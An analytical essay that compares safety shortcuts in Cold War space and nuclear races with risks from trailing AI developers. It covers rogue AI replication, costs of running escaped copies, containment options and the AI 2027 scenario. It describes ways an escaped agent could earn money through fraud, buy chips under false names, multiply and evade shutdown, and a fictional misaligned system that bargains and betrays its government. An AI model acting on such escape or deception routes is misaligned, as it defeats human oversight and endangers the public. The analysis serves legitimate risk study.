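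At a meeting nine days before the launch, technical managers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft. At least three senior people objected at some point but were outvoted: Ivan Prudnikov, who thought the new heat shield needed more testing, and the generals Aleksandr Mrykin and Anatolii Kirillov. Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of the cosmonauts' training, told officials in March that he had full confidence in the flight, but on April 15 he wrote in his diary that "there is no confidence", according to The Space Review.

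Vladimir Komarov took off on April 23. One solar panel failed to open and two of the systems for pointing the spacecraft stopped working, so controllers cancelled the second launch and brought him back. His main parachute jammed in its container, the reserve parachute tangled with a smaller one, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour, killing him.

Investigators concluded that a pressure difference had squeezed the parachute container until the parachute stuck. Engineers circulated another explanation, that workers had baked the capsule's heat protection without covering the parachute container, which left the inside of the container rough and sticky. Either fault would probably have killed the other three cosmonauts too if they had launched.

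None of the objectors had suspected the parachute. At least four drop tests and the earlier flights had not revealed the fault. The only capsule to return from orbit had a hole in it, which evened out the pressure. If the official explanation is right, one more uncrewed flight with an intact capsule could well have exposed the problem.

Vasilii Mishin, who headed the design bureau, complained of constant pressure from above but denied that it caused any errors. He had an obvious interest in denying this, though most of his designers had recommended going ahead. The Space Review blames the pressure to end the long gap, the anniversaries and, perhaps most of all, a system that discouraged dissent.

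### NASA waits for another test

NASA faced a similar choice six years earlier and decided differently. On January 31, 1961, a Redstone rocket carried a chimpanzee named Ham on a short flight into space. The engine delivered too much thrust, so Ham rose 157 miles instead of the planned 115 and landed 422 miles away instead of 290. He survived, but his capsule was taking on water by the time a helicopter lifted it from the sea.

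The spacecraft group was satisfied with quick repairs, and the astronauts were impatient to fly. The rocket's builders, under Wernher von Braun, doubted that the fault would have endangered a person, but they had made seven changes and wanted to test them on a flight without an astronaut. They reminded their colleagues of a rule that nobody would fly until everyone responsible was satisfied. NASA's leaders gave way and added a flight, which went almost exactly to plan on March 24. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on April 12, and Alan Shepard became the first American in space on May 5. If Shepard had been on the March flight, he would have been the first person in space, though not in orbit. NASA acknowledges that the delay let the Soviet Union capture the headlines.

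The decision was less of a sacrifice than it looks in hindsight. When NASA's leaders made it, around the beginning of March, they knew that two of three Soviet tests had failed and did not expect a crewed Soviet flight so soon. Still, they knew they were in a race, and von Braun's engineers could insist on a delay in a way that Prudnikov could not.

The tests before each spacecraft's first crewed flight allow a rough comparison:

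| First crewed flight | Position at the time | Last uncrewed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vostok, April 1961 | Slightly ahead | Two failures in December, two successes in March |
| Mercury-Redstone, May 1961 | Slightly behind | Too much thrust in January, one success in March |
| Soyuz, April 1967 | Behind | Three failures in a row |

The Soviet Union was more careful with Gagarin than with Komarov on Soyuz 1. In January 1961 the Vostok commission decided that two automated flights of the crewed version had to succeed before a cosmonaut could fly. The officials who approved Soyuz 1 lived under the same political system, which suggests that falling behind did affect safety decisions.

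But there are other explanations. Soyuz was a much more complicated spacecraft, and Sergei Korolev, who had led the earlier programme, died in 1966. Korolev also took big risks when the Soviet Union was ahead. He approved the first spacewalk, in 1965, without a fully successful test flight.

### Accidents on the leading side

American nuclear weapons provide the strongest evidence that the leading side takes risks too. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The commanders also went ahead after wind forecasts had worsened. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

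From the late 1950s the US Air Force kept some bombers in the air with live nuclear weapons, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Several crashed:

- **Goldsboro, North Carolina, 1961.** A bomber broke up and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence, and an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Three of the crew died.
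- **Palomares, Spain, 1966.** A bomber collided with its refuelling plane, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland.
- **Thule, Greenland, 1968.** A bomber caught fire and crashed on the sea ice. The explosives in its four bombs spread plutonium, and one of the crew died.

The Air Force ended the flights soon after the Thule crash.

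American nuclear workers had accidents as well. The Trinity Atomic Web Site reproduces official summaries from 1958, including one of an operator who died 35 hours after starting a stirrer in a tank of radioactive material. A total of 228 people died on the two American nuclear submarines that sank, the Thresher and the Scorpion, although Ølgaard thinks their reactors were not to blame. In January 1967, three months before Komarov's death, three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test of Apollo 1. NASA had by then overtaken the Soviet Union but was hurrying to reach the Moon before 1970. Kamanin blamed the fire on American haste and said the Soviet side was not in such a hurry.

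### Believing oneself behind

A state in a race acts on its belief about who is ahead, and that belief can be wrong. During the Second World War, American and British scientists feared that Germany was ahead in building a nuclear bomb, though Germany never got a reactor to work. In December 1942, physicists in Chicago started the world's first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports field in the middle of the city. They had planned to build it in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed construction there and they didn't want to wait. The reactor ran at very low power and hurt nobody.

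The United States hurried to build an atomic bomb because it feared being behind Germany, and it kept hurrying after that fear had gone. By late 1944, captured documents had convinced American investigators that there was no German bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned of this, but almost everyone else carried on. Germany had already surrendered when the United States tested the first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, in the Trinity test. The Army wanted a result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. It did not evacuate the people living nearby, and some of the fallout landed on them.

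Khrushchev's boasts later had a similar effect. Many American officials and politicians believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The Air Force was keeping bombers in the air partly because it feared a surprise missile attack, so the Goldsboro accident can count as a case where the leader thought it might be behind. That doesn't apply to the accidents at Palomares and Thule, which happened years after American officials had learned that the Soviet Union wasn't ahead.

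### Who could fire the weapons?

The Soviet Union controlled its nuclear weapons more strictly than the United States in one important respect. In the 1950s the KGB, not the armed forces, had custody of many Soviet warheads, and guards usually stored them separately from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Soviet leaders did not entirely trust their officers. This made the weapons slower to use in a war, which was a disadvantage for the weaker side. Controls were looser far from home. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes that their officers could physically have fired without permission.

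American control was looser in some places. In late 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with a lone American soldier guarding them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for nuclear weapons in Europe. These are locks that prevent unauthorised use, and in the electronic versions they work roughly as follows:

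1. A switch inside the weapon interrupts the circuit that arms it.
2. The switch closes only when someone enters the right code, which senior commanders hold separately.
3. After several wrong codes, later versions lock themselves or disable the weapon.

If a code has six digits and the lock allows ten attempts, a thief guessing at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. But the lock helps only if people use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force had long set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros. The Air Force denies this.

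A permissive action link protects against misuse but not against accidents, such as an electrical fault that sends the wrong signal to a weapon in a crashing aircraft. Weapons need separate devices to guard against accidents, like the switch at Goldsboro.

The United States was willing to share the idea. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. Later Soviet weapons had similar locks, but it is unclear whether the American example was the reason. The United States was more cautious about sharing the technology. It reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help in the 1990s because the details could have revealed too much about American warheads. After 2001 it helped Pakistan protect its weapons without supplying the locks.

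### Position, secrecy, immature technology or poverty?

Four conditions could explain the Soviet accidents: the Soviet Union was behind, it was a secretive dictatorship, the technology was new, and money was short. All four were more or less present at Mayak, on the K-19, at the R-16 launch pad and on Soyuz 1, so those cases can't show which one mattered. Other cases combine the conditions differently. The table omits new technology because it was present in nearly all of them.

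| Case | Behind? | Secret? | Short of money? | Took the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Soviet accidents | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Mercury, 1961 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Windscale, 1957 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Vostok, 1961 | No | Yes | Partly | Less |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Airborne alert, 1961–68 | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | No | No | No | Yes |

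The Windscale fire shows that a trailing democracy can also cut corners on safety and hide the results. In 1957 Britain was behind both superpowers and rushing to make material for a hydrogen bomb before a test ban could stop it. Managers ran the Windscale reactors in ways their designers had not intended, and one reactor caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over the countryside. Later estimates put the number of cancers at up to about 240. Filters in the chimneys kept the accident from being worse. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them, although some colleagues considered them a waste of money. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full inquiry report secret.

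The newness of the technology better explains why accidents happened at all than why some countries had more of them. Hanford, the American counterpart of Mayak, used equally new technology. It released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air and contaminated the Columbia River, but its workers received far lower doses than Mayak's. Hanford was secret too, so secrecy can't fully explain this difference. Money and how much managers valued workers' health look like better explanations. Mayak's construction also relied heavily on prison labour.

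If being behind was the main cause of Soviet submarine accidents, they should have become rarer as the Soviet navy caught up. By the 1980s it had the largest nuclear submarine fleet in the world, yet Ølgaard lists serious reactor accidents in 1979, 1985 and 1989. This is evidence for lasting causes such as poor maintenance and weak safety rules. It isn't conclusive, because some of these submarines were old and the newest American ones were still better. A fairer test would compare accidents per reactor-year across decades and submarine generations. Ølgaard estimated about one accident per 1,000 reactor-years overall.

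A more basic problem is that historians write more about accidents than about delays. Mercury's extra test is famous because Gagarin flew in the meantime, but a launch that slipped by a month and then went well gets little attention. The table therefore probably exaggerates how often both sides took the risk. Historians could correct for this by collecting every recorded objection in a programme, whether or not an accident followed, and checking how often managers agreed to wait when they were ahead and when they were behind. Comparing secret and public programmes within the same country would help separate the effects of secrecy from those of the type of government.

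The available evidence suggests that being behind explains why Soviet leaders set such tight deadlines, at least for the first bomb and for Soyuz 1. It does not explain why nobody could move those deadlines. The difference between von Braun's engineers and Prudnikov seems more important there, and a state can change it without catching up. But Apollo 1 shows that an open programme can also miss a danger.

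### What carries over to AI

Most of these accidents mainly harmed the side that caused them. Mayak poisoned Soviet villages, the R-16 killed Soviet engineers, and the K-19 killed Soviet sailors. The Soviet government had strong reasons to avoid this and still cut safety. If an AI system could spread harm abroad, its developer would suffer a smaller share of it and have less reason to be careful. Castle Bravo, Palomares and Thule are closer to that case because much of the damage fell on people elsewhere.

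In most models of races, including those that predict when the trailing side will gamble, each side knows roughly how dangerous its choices are. Nedelin evidently misjudged the danger, since he stayed beside the rocket himself rather than simply passing the risk on to others. The objectors to Soyuz 1 worried about the heat shield and overlooked the parachute. If a trailing AI developer misjudges the danger in the same way, better tests would help even if the rivalry stayed just as intense.

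The hazards also differ from those of misaligned AI. A burst pipe on one submarine does not cause failures on others, and Ølgaard points out that the consequences of nuclear ship accidents are fairly local. The closest parallel to a spreading loss of control is the fear before the Trinity test that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists on the project calculated that it could not, despite being in a hurry, but no comparable calculation exists for a misaligned AI system.

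Someone could also mistake an accident for an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* (2006) reports that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, nominated the K-19's crew for the Nobel Peace Prize. He argued that the United States could have mistaken a reactor explosion on board for an attempted nuclear strike on North America, and that its response could have started a world war. This seems unlikely, because a reactor accident is much smaller than a nuclear explosion, and the Cryptologic Almanac notes that the real accident went undetected at the time. The confusion is easier to imagine with AI agents, since Hugging Face at first mistook the break-in by OpenAI's agents for a deliberate attack.

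Secrecy can also keep a warning from people who need it. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in a pressure chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. The Soviet government hid the accident until 1986. In 1967 the Apollo 1 crew died in a fire in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. NASA already knew of other oxygen fires, so hearing about Bondarenko might not have saved the crew. But if a state developer lost control of an AI system and kept quiet, others using the same downloaded model would not know to check their copies.

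## If the leaders stay in control, could a later developer still cause a catastrophe?

A later developer could still cause a catastrophe, but its system would face stronger defences than the leaders' systems did when they were new. Suppose the frontier developers build systems able to cause a catastrophe and keep control of them. A year later, a trailing developer builds one just as capable, takes less care and loses control of it. By then the leaders have stronger systems, and everyone else has had a year to prepare. These defences probably help a great deal against hacking but much less against a new disease. They may help very little if the developer's government hides the loss of control.

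### What an escaped system would need

An escaped system would have to keep enough copies of itself running, and pay for them, for long enough to become dangerous. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, an AI agent might start unauthorised copies of itself without having any grand aim, because training rewards agents for pursuing their tasks aggressively by whatever means they find, and more computing power helps with most tasks.

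Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents multiplying into a large population in their report for METR, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). The agents could earn money, for instance through email fraud, and obtain chips under false names.

The costs are still high. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 20 Nvidia H200 chips just to hold its weights. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, keeping one copy running costs about $440,000 a year. A system that stole $10 million could run about 23 copies for a year, though each could work on many tasks at once. Such a model would have to run in data centres, whose owners keep records and can cut the power, because it couldn't be hidden on home computers. A smaller model could be hidden in far more places but would be less capable.

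Whether the population grows depends on how fast the copies multiply compared with how fast people remove them:

Copies next month = copies now × (1 + new copies per copy − share shut down)

Suppose ten copies of an AI escape and each earns enough to add half a copy a month. If defenders shut down 30% a month, there are about 89 copies after a year. If they shut down 60%, about three are left. Defenders can therefore win without finding every copy at once, but if they stop looking, any surviving copy could start multiplying again.

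A system would need much more to threaten humanity as a whole. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) assumes that such a system would be deeply integrated with key infrastructure and able to keep running without human maintainers. The second condition is very demanding, because people still run the power stations and chip factories. A system would not have to meet that condition to wreck a country's power grid.

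### Why one careless developer might be enough

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that caution among the leaders only delays the danger. He expects that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are widely available and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. If one of them is careless, it could cause a catastrophe even if the rest are cautious.

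The strength of this argument depends on how many failures the world can stop and for how long it has to keep stopping them. If n developers each have a chance p of losing control in any year, and defences stop a share q of these failures, then over t years:

P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − [1 − p(1 − q)]^(n × t)

The table uses invented figures of 20 developers and a 2% chance each per year.

| Share of failures stopped | Risk over one year | Risk over ten years |
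|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 98% |
| 90% | 4% | 33% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 4% |

Defences that stop nine failures in ten look good in the first year but poor after ten years, because the risk accumulates. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that every number stays constant, which is too pessimistic if defences keep improving or careful methods spread. Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without numbers. They think society will probably enter a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI systems could cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. In their view, even solving alignment would not end this state, so people would have to keep preventing disaster indefinitely.

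Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that a few failures will get past the defences. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) explains why they might, even if well-behaved systems are very powerful. (An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is about as capable as people across most kinds of work.) Attack may be easier than defence, the defending systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. Some attacks may be impossible to stop once a dangerous system exists.

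The measures that Byrnes thinks might work are drastic. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, or build an enormous defence system after a first catastrophe. People could also rely on friendly AI systems to stop dangerous ones, but they would give up control of the friendly systems because they couldn't correct them.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that defenders also have to obey the law. A company whose AI system broke into a foreign data centre to delete a rogue copy could be committing a crime, while the rogue copy has no legal owner who could be held responsible. Governments could authorise such break-ins in advance, at least on their own territory.

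*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how an attacker could bypass network security. An AI system could hide, build self-replicating factories, improve itself and attack only when confident of winning. The essay mainly discusses a person ordering this, but a misaligned system could do it unprompted. I find this less worrying for a system that starts a year behind. Factories need land, power and materials, which are hard to conceal, and the leaders' systems would keep improving while the later system built them.

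### Models that people run without precautions

Most research on controlling AI agents assumes that whoever runs them wants to keep control and will take basic precautions such as monitoring. Some users of open-weight models won't. Of the thousands of people who can run a capable model, a few will probably give it money and internet access and leave it unattended.

If most companies stopped publishing model weights, it would help little, because a single publisher can supply everyone. A ban on publishing them would have to be nearly worldwide, and governments would have only the months between a closed model showing a dangerous ability and an open one matching it to enact the ban. Enforcing a ban on copies that people had already downloaded would take intrusive surveillance.

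A state in a race probably has the money and the motive to take at least some precautions, so the most careless operator may well be a small firm or a hobbyist. But a government ministry can run many more copies of a large model than a hobbyist can, and it can connect them to important systems.

### How careful developers could contain careless ones

The hopeful reply is that careful developers will together be strong enough to contain careless ones. They could stop a careless developer from deploying a dangerous system, or keep the system from doing much harm. Either way, they have to keep building AI, because otherwise the careless developers will eventually have the strongest systems. They also have to go slowly enough to avoid causing a catastrophe themselves.

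To contain the risk from later projects, careful developers would share their safety methods widely and guard their weights against theft. Governments would watch for large AI projects abroad, much as they watch for nuclear programmes, and put pressure on those that took no precautions. Safe systems would find and repair security holes. They would also compete with an escaped system for money and customers, and a business would have little reason to hire a rogue agent secretly if it could openly hire a better one.

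The leaders should also have the advantage of numbers. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering us and controlling more resources. By the same reasoning, an escaped system with a few dozen copies is at a disadvantage against leaders who can run millions. However, the leaders' copies are mostly busy with paid work and research. Somebody has to decide to use them for defence, and they need permission to enter the networks where the escaped system is operating.

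Hardening the targets would depend less on who was ahead. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper's optimistic case for protecting American infrastructure, even from a superintelligence. If that worked everywhere, it would no longer matter much whether a dangerous system came from a leading company, a hostile state or a downloaded model. But somebody has to do the work before the attack. Many hospitals and utilities run the same software for years, and a lag of several months is not long enough to replace it all.

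### Stopping a system that has already spread

Nobody has a reliable way to remove a dangerous AI system once it has spread around the world. Vermeer assessed three measures that the United States might take quickly and on its own, and judged none of them dependable.

A nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground creates an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. The pulse is strong enough to do this over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the pulse's strength tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. The explosions could do more damage to the power grid that people depend on than to the AI system. Other nuclear powers could also mistake them for a first strike and retaliate.

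**An internet shutdown** could most easily target the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. Most name lookups would fail about a day after a shutdown, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Stopping the networks that route traffic would be more effective, but most of the largest are probably outside the United States. There are too many exchange points (more than 1,000) and undersea cables (about 600) to disconnect them all, though disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Even then, the AI system would survive on the machines it had already reached, and people would have to remove it without using the internet.

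Defenders could release **another AI system**, either one that spreads from machine to machine and uses up the computing power the rogue system needs, or one that hunts for copies and deletes them. Vermeer considers this the most promising of the three options but highly speculative. A hunter that people can fully control may be too constrained to win, and one with more freedom could itself escape. The defenders' system could use whole data centres, which would be an important advantage over a rogue system that had to scrounge for computing power.

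That advantage is greatest if the system escaped from a trailing developer, because the defenders would also have better models. If a leader's newest system had escaped, the AI hunting it might be weaker. Vermeer's conclusions apply only to the worst cases. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, which could be enough if people acted early.

### Does a lead help equally against every kind of attack?

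A lead should help most against hacking. In principle, the leaders' systems could find any flaw a year before the later system does, and a fix is easy to copy to millions of machines. It is also easier to break into a system than to achieve anything lasting by doing so. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, though he thinks AI will change some of the reasons for this. Old equipment that nobody updates remains the weak point, because attackers can single it out and defenders can't always fix it.

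A lead in AI helps much less against a biological attack once the attack has begun. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of capable AI virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophe. They are concerned with people who intend harm, but an escaped AI system could use the same knowledge. The leaders' systems might design a vaccine within days, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it would take much longer. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows about 4,000-fold in two months.

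A lead is more useful for preparing defences. DNA synthesis companies can screen orders, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and improve building ventilation. To cause a pandemic, an escaped system would also need a laboratory and a person or robot to work in it. If it depended on people for electricity, killing them would endanger the system too. A pandemic therefore seems more likely to result from misuse, or from a system pursuing some other aim without regard for its own future, than from a system trying to secure its survival.

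Physical force favours the defenders even more, provided the system starts with nothing. It would have no soldiers or factories, and the leading states have plenty of both. The situation is very different if a trailing state has connected the system to its own weapons. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, and having a better AI model would give the leading states little protection against missiles already in flight. The risk then depends on what the trailing state has allowed its system to control.

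### The bargain in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings, and in one of them a trailing state's misaligned system faces a stronger one. In this "slowdown" ending, the fictional American company OpenBrain discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, shuts it down and builds safer successors. China's leading system, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, but nobody in China stops it.

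DeepCent-2 is the weaker system because China has less computing power. The Americans make a deal with it instead of destroying it, giving it some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. It then betrays its own government and later sabotages the government's attempts to suppress protests.

The scenario supports the hopeful view in one respect, since the trailing state's system does not cause a global catastrophe. But the American side has a stronger system and still finds it safer to make concessions to DeepCent-2 than to fight it, because a weaker system can bargain if it can do enough damage.

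This outcome depends on several conditions. The leaders must have an aligned system and learn that the Chinese one is misaligned. The weaker system must have aims that a deal can satisfy, and it must expect the other side to keep its word. An agent that was only trying to get a high score on a task might have nothing to negotiate about. The scenario also has one dominant American company facing one Chinese rival. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario published by the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind. A lead that short would leave OpenBrain less time to shut down a misaligned model and start again.

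The researchers wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, so it shows that such an outcome is coherent, but not how likely it is. The slowdown ending also isn't a model to copy, since Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo's team has since published its preferred future, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify that both sides comply. If such a ban covered trailing states too, there would be fewer dangerous systems to contain.

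### When a state hides the failure

All these defences work better early, so a state that delays reporting an escape makes them less effective. If copies of the escaped system double every week, their number grows 256-fold in eight weeks. Local measures such as cutting the power to one building would then no longer be enough, leaving only the options that Vermeer considers unreliable. He stresses that governments need to agree on a joint response before a crisis, but they can't start that response until somebody reports the problem.

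Silence also makes the attack hard to interpret. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and found that they needed to establish who or what was behind it to shape an international response. A victim that mistook the accident for a deliberate attack, as Hugging Face first did, might not believe a denial from a government that had said nothing until the victim complained. The victim might then retaliate against the one government whose engineers knew how the system worked.

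States may also shield their AI systems from foreign interference. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects, through hacking or even attacks on their data centres. An obvious response for a threatened state is to put its data centres underground and keep their location secret. If it then lost control of a system inside, other countries could not cut the system's power or delete it, and might not know it was there.

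A data centre with no internet connection is hard for foreign hackers to enter and also hard for an AI system to leave. This protection lasts only as long as the isolation does, and a state that has paid for a powerful system will want to use it. Connecting the system to a military network would give it a way out without giving foreign governments any more access to it.

The threat of sabotage gives a state another reason to conceal an accident, because admitting to one would reveal that it has a dangerous system. Reporting would be less risky if other governments promised to provide technical help and not to attack the rest of the programme. They would have to make that promise before an accident and persuade a suspicious rival that they meant it.
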